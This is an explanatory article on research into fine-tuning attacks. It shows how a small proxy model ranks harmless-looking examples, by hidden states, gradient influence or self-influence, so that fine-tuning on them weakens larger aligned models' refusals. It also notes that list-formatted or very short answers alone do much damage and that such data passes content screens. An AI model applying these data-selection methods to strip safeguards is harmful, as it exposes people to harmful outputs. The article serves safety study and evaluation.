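# Can a small model's judgements guide attacks on much larger aligned models?

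## Fine-tuning, safety training and the use of a stand-in model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. An aligned model is a language model that its developer has trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Companies and researchers routinely fine-tune such models, which means training them further on their own examples to suit a particular job. Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every example is harmless. In later experiments, researchers used a small model to pick out the harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals the most, and the same examples also weakened the refusals of larger models.

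### Where refusals come from

Every such model starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each next token in the text slightly more probable. A pretrained model can write fluently and knows a good deal, but it has no tendency to refuse, so it continues a request for help with a burglary as it would any other text.

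Two techniques then turn the pretrained network into an aligned model. In instruction tuning, the developer trains it on requests paired with example answers, and when a request is harmful, the example answer is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Meta used both techniques to add guardrails to Llama-2-7b-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that much of the research in this area relies on.

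A company may also put filters around its model, but the model's tendency to refuse depends on the same parameters as its grammar and arithmetic, so training that changes those parameters can change that tendency too. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence of "shallow alignment", meaning that safety training works mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. A model that opens with an apology will usually go on to refuse, so training on unrelated material may prevent refusals if it changes how answers open.

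### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

An example for fine-tuning consists of a request u and the answer a that the trainer wants. With θ for the aligned model's parameters, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ that makes this sum small:

− Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Each term is the loss on one example. It is close to zero if the model already gives the wanted answer with near certainty, and large if the model gives that answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction, so the gradient determines the direction in which an example moves the model's parameters. The formula has no term for refusals, so nothing in the procedure preserves them unless the training set contains some.

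In full fine-tuning every parameter may change, which takes a great deal of memory in a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the figure at 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the model's own numbers alone. Most of those numbers sit in large matrices, and each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output becomes

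h = Wx + BAx

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and the trainer chooses rank 8, then A has 8 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 8 columns. A reduces the input to 8 numbers, and B maps those to the 8,192 outputs. W holds 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers, none of which change. A and B together hold 8 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 131,072, about 0.2 per cent as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule that A and B hold rank × (inputs + outputs) numbers, while W holds inputs × outputs. The saving therefore grows with the matrix, because doubling both dimensions of W quadruples its count but only doubles the count for A and B at the same rank.

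Training starts with B at zero, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. After training, the trainer can either add BA into W, which leaves an ordinary model that runs at its original speed, or keep the thin matrices as a small separate file. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed in training to 350 gigabytes. Much of this saving comes from the optimiser, the routine that carries out the training steps, because it commonly keeps running averages for every number it trains. At rank 4, with only some of the matrices adapted, the file to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

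However, BA can shift a layer's output only along as many directions as its rank, which is 8 in the example. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a new task needs few directions, and LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better on their language tests. The experiments below suggest that weakening a refusal also needs few directions.

### Grading the answers

Researchers measure how fine-tuning changes a model's refusals by sending it a few hundred harmful requests before and after training and grading the answers. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The harmfulness score is the average grade, from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), that a judge, usually another language model, gives the answers. Later work has largely borrowed its rubric from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng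 and colleagues, 2023). Under that rubric, an answer gets a 1 if it declines or changes the subject, a 3 if it takes up the request without due caution but contains nothing glaringly harmful, and a 5 if it carries out the request in full.

Models with the same average harmfulness score can differ in how many requests they fully carry out. If half the answers score 1 and half score 5, the average is 3. It is also 3 if every answer scores 3, but then the model has not fully carried out any request.

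Studies also disagree on what counts as an answer. The simpler method searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success for the attacker. A stricter method counts only replies that a judge grades 5. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, applied both to Llama-2-7b-Chat after fine-tuning it on openly harmful examples, and got success rates of 95.3 per cent by keywords and 65.8 per cent by the judge. Where a study reports both figures, the judge's is more reliable, because the keyword method can count harmless replies as harmful. For example, a test request from Qi and colleagues asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism. The model wrote an article concluding that no such link exists, but the keyword method marked it as harmful because it contained no apology.

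### The finding of 2023 and its standing now

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised the share of its answers with a grade of 5 from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that had no harmful content but cast the model as an unconditionally obedient assistant raised the share from 0 to 87.3 per cent.

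Both of those were deliberate attacks, but the most important result here came from ordinary, well-meant training on public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is a similar collection about images.

| Model | Benign training data | Answers graded 5, before | Answers graded 5, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
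| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers less often after five passes through Alpaca (23.0 per cent) than after one, perhaps because an overfitted model gives worse answers of every kind, including harmful ones. Mixing a thousand safety examples into Alpaca reduced the share of harmful answers from 31.8 to 22.1 per cent, still four times the share before fine-tuning.

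Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: the model forgets its safety training, or training it to be helpful conflicts with caution. They also anticipated the attack discussed here, in which someone searches for the harmless data that most weakens a model's safety. A provider that screens training data for harmful content would find nothing to remove.

The models in that study are now old, and OpenAI's list of retired products, *Deprecations*, gives October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The finding still holds in newer models, with qualifications. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight newer chat models, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five benign datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose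 by at least 10 percentage points.

The effect of fine-tuning depended mostly on the data. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions mostly did no harm, except that GSM8K raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA. On the three instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34 to 59 per cent of harmful requests after LoRA and 54 to 84 per cent after full fine-tuning, up from 0.7 per cent before either. The two methods used different training settings, so the choice of method may not explain the whole gap.

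The evidence on fine-tuning with mathematics data conflicts. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B, after LoRA training on GSM8K. But when Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same dataset, it complied with no more than 1.4 per cent of harmful requests. Differences in training settings may explain the conflict, since Qi and colleagues found earlier that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more. It would therefore be rash to call any dataset safe or unsafe without naming the model and the training recipe.

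Cao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned models forget which requests are harmful. On each aligned model they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal state to sort harmful requests from harmless ones, and then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, and to 87 per cent in the others. The first result was less clear on requests from unfamiliar sources, and a probe cannot establish causation. Still, the weakened models seem to recognise harmful requests but refuse them less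 often, which fits the view that safety training is concentrated in the opening of the answer.

If almost any instruction data can weaken refusals somewhat, a claim to have found especially damaging data needs a comparison. The usual one is the random baseline, the result of fine-tuning on the same number of random examples. He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples and got an attack success rate of 13.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points over five runs, and a harmfulness score of 1.6. Guan and colleagues ran a similar test with the same model and dataset and got a score of 1.13, slightly below the untouched model's 1.18, but they used different test requests and a different judge. Absolute figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the gap between selected data and the random baseline from the same study is more informative.

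### Estimating what one example will do

Training a model separately on each candidate example to find which ones hurt it would take too long. Influence instead estimates, from gradients alone, how training on one example z would change the loss on another example z′. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived the version that most of this research uses.

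Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss on z, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step. One step on z moves the parameters from θ to

θ′ = θ − η g(z)

For a small move, the loss on z′ changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

loss(z′; θ′) − loss(z′; θ) ≈ g(z′) · (θ′ − θ) = −η g(z) · g(z′)

The dot is the inner product, found by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. Training on z lowers the loss on z′ when the inner product is positive and raises it when the inner product is negative.

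In a model with only two parameters, a test example has gradient (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01. A training example with gradient (1, 2) has an inner product of 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 with the test gradient, so one step on it lowers the test loss by about 0.04. For a training example with gradient (−1, 0.5), the inner product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5, so one step on it raises the test loss by about 0.015.

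For an attack on refusals, z′ is a harmful request together with an answer that complies, and z is a candidate from a benign dataset. A high score means that training on the harmless example should make the harmful answer more probable. This can be true even if nothing in the wording of z suggests it, because the score depends only on the directions of the two gradients. He and colleagues ranked benign data this way, but noted as a weakness that a lower loss on a few harmful answers is not the same as a higher attack success rate.

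An example's influence on itself, called self-influence, is the inner product of its gradient with itself, so a gradient of (1, 2) scores 5 and one of (−1, 0.5) scores 1.25. Self-influence tends to be high for unusual examples. Garima and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the pictures in an image dataset and sorted the whole set by self-influence. More than 80 per cent of the wrong labels were in the first fifth of the list. Guan and colleagues later used the same score to look for unusual examples in benign text, a method that needs no harmful examples for comparison.

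The formula holds for one small step of plain gradient descent. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, the gradients change along the way, and the usual optimisers rescale them. Garima and colleagues dealt with the first two problems by adding up the products at copies of the model saved during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, cautions that using only selected copies may reduce accuracy. In a digit-reading network with 240,000 parameters, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step correlated at 0.978. A language model with 7 billion parameters is nearly thirty thousand times larger, and He and colleagues computed their scores only once, at the start of training. Testing whether the scores pick out damaging data therefore requires fine-tuning a model on the selected data and grading its answers.

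### What an attacker can see

Calculating influence requires gradients, which can only be computed with access to the model's parameters, also called weights. Qi and colleagues described two situations an attacker might face. In the first, the target model, whose safety training is under attack, has downloadable weights, as the Llama models do. The attacker can compute any gradient, choose any training method, and keep the data private. In the second, a company keeps the weights private and fine-tunes the model on data that customers upload. The customer can use the finished model but can't see any gradients.

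A hosted service can also inspect the uploaded data. In 2023 such checks were weak. OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted, though GPT-4 as a judge gave all 100 the highest harmfulness grade, which suggests that a stricter screen was possible. But a better screen for harmful content would not catch benign data, which is why an attacker facing a hosted service would want to use it.

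OpenAI is phasing out new fine-tuning jobs on its hosted closed models. Since May 7, 2026, it has refused them from organisations that had never run one. On July 2 it extended the refusal to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027 it will stop taking new jobs from its remaining customers. Google Cloud documents tuning of its closed Gemini models on customers' data, with a choice of small adapter sizes.

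For models with open weights, the trend is the opposite. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* offers both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, and full fine-tuning as potentially higher in quality. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that trains open models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Customers set the data and the loss in their own code, and the company's machines compute the gradients and update the weights, so customers no longer have to own the hardware to fine-tune a very large open model.

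An attacker who cannot see the target's gradients can compute gradients on a proxy model instead, usually a smaller one with open weights, and hope that the results carry over. Even when the target's weights are public, a small proxy saves computation, because scoring a dataset requires a gradient for every example. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model's gradients cannot be compared by inner product with a 70-billion-parameter model's. The attacker instead transfers the ranking, as a short list of examples. The formula does not guarantee that this list will be useful against another model, so this has to be tested by experiment.

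A small model can guide an attack on a large one in several ways besides ranking training data. The attacker can use it to steer the large model's answer by shifting the large model's probabilities at each token towards the small model's. This leaves the large model's parameters unchanged, but the attacker needs access to its probabilities, which a closed service may not reveal. A small model can also write prompts, trying different wordings until the large model no longer refuses. For that, the attacker only needs to send text and read the replies, as any user can.

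## Data chosen by a 7-billion-parameter model and reused on other models

He et al. used Llama-2-7b-Chat to search Alpaca and Dolly for the 100 harmless examples most likely to weaken its refusals. The model refused less after they fine-tuned it on those examples. They then used it as a proxy for other models, fine-tuning them on the same examples without repeating the search, and those models also refused less.

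Before the search, they used keyword filters to remove examples with harmful wording and examples whose answer was a refusal. The filters appear to have worked. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, ran the Alpaca selection through Llama Guard, a classifier that detects harmful text, and it flagged none of the examples.

### Ranking by hidden states and by gradients

He and colleagues tried two ways of ranking benign examples. Both compare each one with a handful of harmful examples, which pair a harmful request with an answer that complies. They took the harmful examples from the openly harmful training set of Qi and colleagues, by default using only the illegal activities category.

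One ranking uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token on the way to predicting the next. He and colleagues took the final hidden state h(z) at the last token of the answer, by which point the network has processed the whole example, and measured closeness by cosine similarity:

cos(h(z), h(z′)) = h(z) · h(z′) / (|h(z)| |h(z′)|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each harmful example z′, the method picks the benign examples z with the highest values. This takes only one pass through the network per example and no gradients, but it relies on the hypothesis that if the network represents two texts similarly, training on them will have similar effects.

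The other ranking uses gradients to estimate the effect of training directly, through the influence formula given earlier. Raw inner products favoured examples with short answers, so He and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same magnitude and compared only directions. They also computed the loss over only the opening tokens of each answer, because the opening usually determines whether a model refuses.

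Closeness to the harmful gradients predicted attack success poorly. On Alpaca, fine-tuning on the 100 closest examples gave an attack success rate of 46.6 per cent, while the 100 most distant gave 53.1 per cent. On Dolly, the closest examples gave 4.9 per cent, less than the 8.2 per cent from random ones, and the most distant gave 47.9 per cent.

The remedy was a second set of references, with the same harmful requests but safe answers. If g_harm is the average gradient for the complying answers and g_safe the average for the safe ones, the new score is

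score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe = g(z) · (g_harm − g_safe)

The form on the right shows why this helps. Both averages come from the same requests, so they share features such as the topic and what is common to writing any answer in English. Subtracting one average from the other cancels these shared features and leaves the direction that separates complying from refusing.

Suppose, ignoring scaling, that each gradient has two entries, one for topic and style and one for compliance. Let g_harm be (3, 1) and g_safe be (3, −1). Example A, with gradient (1, −0.2), resembles the harmful examples in topic but pushes slightly towards refusal. Example B, with gradient (0.2, 0.9), has little to do with the topic but pushes towards compliance. An attacker would want B to rank higher, but scoring by closeness to g_harm alone gives A 2.8 and B 1.5. Scoring by the difference g_harm − g_safe,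 which is (0, 2), gives A −0.4 and B 1.8.

With the safe references included, the highest-ranked Alpaca examples produced a success rate of 66.5 per cent and the lowest-ranked 3.8 per cent. On Dolly the figures were 53.3 and 17.5 per cent.

The attack's success still depends heavily on the choice of references. When He and colleagues took the harmful examples from the hate-speech category instead, the success rate on Alpaca fell from 66.5 to 40.2 per cent. In another check, halving the number of harmful examples cut the rate from 54.8 to 17.1 per cent. Guan and colleagues later criticised the method for depending on outside reference data, and these figures support their criticism.

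### The same hundred examples on four models

For the transfer tests, He and colleagues used the 100 Alpaca examples already selected with Llama-2-7b-Chat to apply full fine-tuning to three more models: the larger Llama-2-13b-Chat, Llama-3-8B from Meta's next generation, and Google's Gemma-7B. They then gave each model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. A judge based on GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and only a grade of 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The margins are the gaps to the random baseline, in percentage points.

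| Target model | Chosen by hidden states | Margin, hidden states | Chosen by gradients | Margin, gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 71.0 ± 2.0 | 58.0 | 66.5 ± 5.5 | 53.5 | 13.0 ± 8.6 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 71.8 ± 3.6 | 43.0 | 61.8 ± 4.0 | 33.0 | 28.8 ± 8.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0 ± 9.5 | 31.1 | 43.3 ± 11.3 | 17.4 | 25.9 ± 3.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 49.3 ± 5.1 | 15.1 | 48.8 ± 7.5 | 14.6 | 34.2 ± 8.0 |

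The selected data did more damage than random data on every model. Results vary widely between runs, but not enough to account for even the small gaps on Gemma-7B. The 15-point margin there is about three and a half times its standard error, the uncertainty that remains after averaging five runs of each kind. On the two Llama-2 models, the examples chosen by hidden states did slightly more harm than 100 openly harmful examples, which gave 65.8 per cent on the 7B model and 65.2 per cent on the 13B.

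When examples are chosen by hidden states, their margin over random examples shrinks steadily down the table, from 58 points to 15. On the 13B model, the margin fell because random examples became more damaging, at 28.8 per cent instead of 13.0. The selected examples were as damaging there as on the 7B model (71.8 against 71.0 per cent), so the drop there is not explained by the ranking working less well on models less like the proxy. On Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, the selected data did less harm than on the proxy and the random data did more, in about equal measure.

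Gemma-7B was also trained with a lower learning rate than the others, which may have held its figures down. He and colleagues did not have the other models make their own rankings of Alpaca. If Gemma-7B's own top 100 had also produced about 49 per cent, the small margin would reflect Gemma-7B's response to benign data in general, and the attacker would have lost nothing by using the proxy. A result of 70 per cent from its own choice would have meant that the proxy was a poor substitute.

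On the Dolly data, which He and colleagues tried only on the two Llama-2 models, the advantage over random selection did not shrink from 7B to 13B. With examples chosen by hidden states, the success rate on the 7B model was 31.8 ± 6.0 per cent, against 8.2 ± 5.0 for random ones. On the 13B model it was 63.1 ± 7.1, against 19.7 ± 13.4, so the margin grew from 24 points to 43. With examples chosen by gradients, the margin stayed at about 45 points. The fall on Alpaca and the rise on Dolly are each about two and a half standard errors, so there is no good reason to trust one over the other. Two datasets and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend with size.

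He and colleagues considered the gradient ranking more dependable than the hidden-state ranking because it did much better on Dolly with the 7B model. But their figures show little advantage in it for an attacker who wants to reuse the list on other models. On Alpaca, the hidden-state ranking, which takes less computation, did at least as well on all four models, and on Dolly the two were practically equal on the 13B model (63.1 and 64.3 per cent).

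The experiment is a modest test of whether a small model can guide an attack on a large one. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters is less than a doubling, and the other two targets are about the size of the proxy, so they test transfer between model families and generations instead. All four models date from 2023 or 2024. None is closed, because He and colleagues deliberately used only models whose developers had also released an unaligned version, so that their method would not give anyone a new capability. Guan and colleagues later extended this kind of test to 70 billion parameters, with a different ranking.

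### Keyword and judge scores

He and colleagues also scored every run by keywords, and the results differ widely from the judge's. After Llama-2-13b-Chat was trained on the gradient-chosen Alpaca examples, the rate was 88.2 per cent by keywords and 61.8 per cent by the judge.

The margin over random depends on the method, because keywords don't add the same amount to every figure. The table gives both sets of margins in percentage points.

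| Data and ranking | Judge, 7B | Judge, 13B | Keywords, 7B | Keywords, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, hidden states | 58.0 | 43.0 | 75.9 | 60.0 |
| Alpaca, gradients | 53.5 | 33.0 | 77.1 | 51.0 |
| Dolly, hidden states | 23.6 | 43.4 | 31.7 | 27.3 |
| Dolly, gradients | 45.1 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 28.0 |

Measured by refusal keywords, the margin over random data shrinks from 7B to 13B in every row, including the Dolly rows that looked like exceptions. This is mostly due to the random baseline. After training on random Dolly examples, the 13B model answered 46.3 per cent of the harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, but the judge gave only 19.7 per cent of its answers a 5. Most of the answers without a refusal phrase were too vague, short or cautious to count as full compliance. After training on examples chosen by hidden states, 73.6 per cent of answers contained no refusal phrase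 and 63.1 per cent earned a 5. Selection therefore had less effect on whether the 13B model refused than on how fully it complied when it didn't refuse.

The judge's figures are the better measure of harm, so the Dolly result holds, but it concerns the content of answers. Some of it may also come from their format, because models trained on the selected examples tend to answer in numbered steps, and a judge that checks for complete instructions may score such answers higher.

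Wang and colleagues found the same problem in 2026 with different data and a newer judge. Two of their fine-tuned models had success rates of 95 and 96 per cent when measured by keywords, but average harmfulness scores of 2.43 and 1.90. A model can therefore score near 100 per cent by keywords even if most of its answers are of little use to an attacker.

### How much the list format explains

He and colleagues found many lists among the selected examples. The top Alpaca examples ranked by hidden states were all questions with numbered or bulleted answers. The gradient ranking produced a more varied set, but 45 of its 100 examples asked for a list. With hate-speech references, 32 of the 100 were sums or unit conversions.

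Perhaps an attacker can skip the ranking and just collect lists. He and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-Chat, again with 100 examples and five runs. Lists picked at random from Alpaca gave a success rate of 39.4 ± 7.0 per cent, and maths examples picked at random gave 56.3 ± 10.0 per cent. They also took the random examples that had given 13.0 per cent and changed only the answers, rewriting them as lists, which raised the rate to 55.5 ± 5.4 per cent.

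Rewriting the answers recovers 42.5 of the 58 points that separate random examples from those chosen by hidden states, or nearly three-quarters. It requires no gradients, harmful references or proxy model. The ranking did reveal the pattern, which would have been hard to guess, that tips on saving money undermine safety training. Once the pattern is known, though, using the model to choose examples adds only about 15 points.

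*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) casts doubt on even that remainder. It clustered examples by the similarity of their hidden states, picked a cluster of list-format questions and sampled 100 of them at random. These did 15.7 per cent more damage than the 100 examples closest to harmful ones. The paper's explanation is that training examples that resemble one another push the model harder in one direction. That would also explain why He and colleagues' random lists did less damage than their ranked ones, since they found the random lists by searching for typical phrases and those lists presumably varied more. The clustering still relied on a model's hidden states, but it needed no harmful examples for comparison.

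The gradient ranking also worked on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that all have much the same form, which is evidence that it captures more than format. The 100 highest-ranked problems gave a success rate of 53.4 ± 4.0 per cent on Llama-2-7b-Chat, compared with 41.0 ± 17.5 for random problems and 19.4 ± 16.0 for the lowest-ranked. All three versions of the model solved about a fifth of the test problems, so the differences in safety had little to do with how much maths they had learned. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison defensively, to filter out the most dangerous examples. Ranking by hidden states gave the reverse of the intended result on GSM8K, with a success rate of 18.3 per cent for its top 100 problems and 47.3 for its bottom 100. It may have done well on Alpaca largely because it selected lists, which GSM8K lacks.

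He and colleagues suggest that training on lists weakens refusals by changing how answers begin. Refusals typically open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so a model that has learned to open with the number 1, as in a numbered list, has already passed the point at which it would have refused. This agrees with the finding of Cao and colleagues that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) reached the same conclusion on another set of requests, and attributes the loss of safety to a stronger tendency to comply. Gradient comparisons also provide weak support. On a scale from −1 to 1, lists had a similarity of 0.05 to the harmful examples, compared with 0.01 for GSM8K problems and about −0.04 for random examples.

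A format-based explanation would also account for the transfer between models, because the text contains the same numbered lists whichever model trains on it. However, He et al. ran their format tests only on the 7B model, so their data can't show how much of the damage to Llama-2-13b-Chat, Llama-3-8B or Gemma-7B came from the list format itself.

The format of the test requests also matters. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless examples, once with every instruction asking for a list and once with every instruction asking for a poem. They then tested each version on 2,134 harmful requests in each style. Compliance rose sharply when the style of the request matched the training data, and much less otherwise. Some of the requests came from AdvBench, where requests often ask for a tutorial or step-by-step instructions.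 A model trained on lists is therefore more likely to comply with AdvBench requests, so He and colleagues' figures probably overstate how readily it would comply with harmful requests in general.

Guan and colleagues repeated the gradient method on Llama-2-7b-Chat, using the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues and GPT-4 as the judge. The selected Alpaca examples produced an average harmfulness score of 3.52, compared with 1.13 for random ones. On Dolly, the scores were 3.40 and 1.21. Openly harmful examples produced a score of 3.55, hardly more than the selected benign ones.

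Guan and colleagues also objected that training on only 100 examples makes a model less capable in general. Its score on a common test of general ability dropped from 5.40 to 4.06, and users might notice and abandon it. When Guan and colleagues continued the training on ordinary data, the safety damage from He and colleagues' selection also faded faster than the damage from their own. These problems are serious for an attacker who wants other people to adopt the weakened model, but minor for one who only wants answers to harmful requests.

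### Retests on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, applied the gradient ranking to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ranked the data separately with each model, so they tested the ranking but not whether one model's selections transfer to another. They also used LoRA and 1,000 examples instead of 100. Across two datasets and three sets of harmful requests, the selected examples did more damage than random ones in 14 of 18 comparisons. On Llama-3-8B with Alpaca, the success rate on one test set was 49 per cent with selected examples and 25 per cent with random ones.

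All four failures involved Llama-3.1-8B, and three came from Alpaca. On the same test set, its top-ranked Alpaca examples gave 11.0 per cent, random ones 22.5 and the lowest-ranked 2.5. The ranking still put very safe examples at the bottom, but it missed the most damaging ones. Li and colleagues' own method, which compares hidden states from a single layer with both harmful and safe references, found examples that gave 49.5 per cent. Lists were again common, making up 87 per cent of answers in the 1,000 examples that this method ranked highest for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 28 per cent in Alpaca as a whole.

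Wang and colleagues came closer to repeating the transfer test. In October 2026 they reported results for three models trained with LoRA on He and colleagues' Alpaca top 100: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B (from 2025). The table shows average harmfulness scores on AdvBench.

| Target model | Ordinary Alpaca data | Alpaca top 100 | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 1.20 | 4.74 |
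| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 1.59 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.04 | 4.59 |

The old list had a clear effect only on Llama-3.1-8B, where the gap from ordinary data was about half a grade, and was similar on two other sets of requests. On Qwen3-4B, the difference was at most 0.12 on any of the three sets. On Llama-3.2-3B, the list did slightly less harm than ordinary data on one set. He and colleagues had measured an average of about 4 with Llama-2-7b-Chat.

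Part of the drop may be due to LoRA, which did less damage than full fine-tuning in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues' recipe also had little effect with ordinary data. Alpaca barely affected Llama-3.1-8B here, whereas it weakened refusals in all of Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs. But the same recipe broke all three models when the data were openly harmful. The selected benign examples had worked as well as harmful ones on Llama-2-7b-Chat, but they were far less effective than harmful ones on these newer models. Two of the three targets are also smaller than the model that chose the examples, and the third is barely larger, so the retest provides little evidence about whether such a list would work on a much bigger model.

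## From 7 to 70 billion parameters

Guan and colleagues tested a much larger gap in size by using Llama-2-7b-Chat to pick 100 benign examples and then fine-tuning Llama-2-70b-Chat on them. The larger model became more willing to answer harmful requests. It is less clear how much of that was due to the small model's choices, because the tuning method and training settings changed along with the size.

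### Looking for unusual examples

Guan and colleagues based their method on a guess that an aligned model has learned to behave safely across a familiar range of requests and answers, and that harmful examples lie outside that range. They reasoned that some harmless examples lie outside it too, and that training on these might move the parameters in a similarly damaging way. As partial support, they cite earlier findings that models represent harmful and harmless requests differently in their hidden states, and that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representations further when the data contain more harmful examples.

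To find unusual examples they used self-influence, which avoids He and colleagues' dependence on reference examples.

The reasoning has a gap, however, because self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how hard an example pushes the parameters but not in which direction. The gradients (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both score 5, yet if training on one weakened refusals, training on the other would strengthen them. Guan and colleagues removed the most obvious examples that would strengthen refusals by using keywords to delete refusals from both datasets, along with anything openly harmful, leaving 14,624 examples in Dolly and about 50,000 in Alpaca. A high score still doesn't ensure that a remaining example would weaken refusals. The reasoning could hold anyway if refusal is fragile enough that a hard push in almost any direction disturbs it.

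### The bias towards short answers

In a first trial, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 examples with the highest self-influence in each dataset. This made the model's answers clearly more harmful than training on random examples did. But over 90 per cent of the selected examples had very short answers. Many of these examples were trivia questions answered in one or two words, and a couple looked like leftover test entries.

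Averaging probably explains the bias. The training loss is usually the mean over an answer's tokens, so the gradient is also a mean. The gradients of different tokens partly cancel when averaged, so a long answer tends to have a smaller gradient than a one-word answer.

Guan and colleagues then checked whether short answers do damage by themselves. They fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time, picked at random from those with a given answer length. Answers of fewer than four tokens made it exceptionally harmful, although this check covered only requests about illegal activity. Shallow alignment would explain the result, since a very short answer consists entirely of opening tokens. The result also means an attacker could do this kind of damage by sorting a dataset by answer length, without a proxy model.

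The resulting model is of little use to an attacker, because it answers harmful requests in a word or two as well. On MT-Bench, an 80-question test of general ability, it scored 1.58 after training on the Dolly selection and 1.60 after training on the Alpaca selection, compared with 5.40 for the untouched model.

Guan and colleagues therefore added a term for length. With S(z) for the self-influence of example z and L(z) for the number of tokens in its answer, the corrected score is

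score(z) = log(S(z) + 1) + log(L(z) + 1)

They took logarithms because self-influence and length have very different ranges. Self-influence mostly ran from about 100 to 1,000,000, and length from 0 to about 1,000. In natural logarithms these ranges span about 9 and 7 units, so length can change an example's score by nearly as much as self-influence can.

Suppose one example has a two-token answer and a self-influence of 100,000, and another has a 200-token answer and a self-influence of 5,000. Self-influence alone puts the first far ahead. The corrected score gives the first log(100,001) + log(3) = 12.6 and the second log(5,001) + log(201) = 13.8, so the second ranks higher.

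A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the formula ranks examples by (S + 1) × (L + 1). Multiplying the two quantities directly would give practically the same order, although Guan and colleagues write that it would let self-influence dominate.

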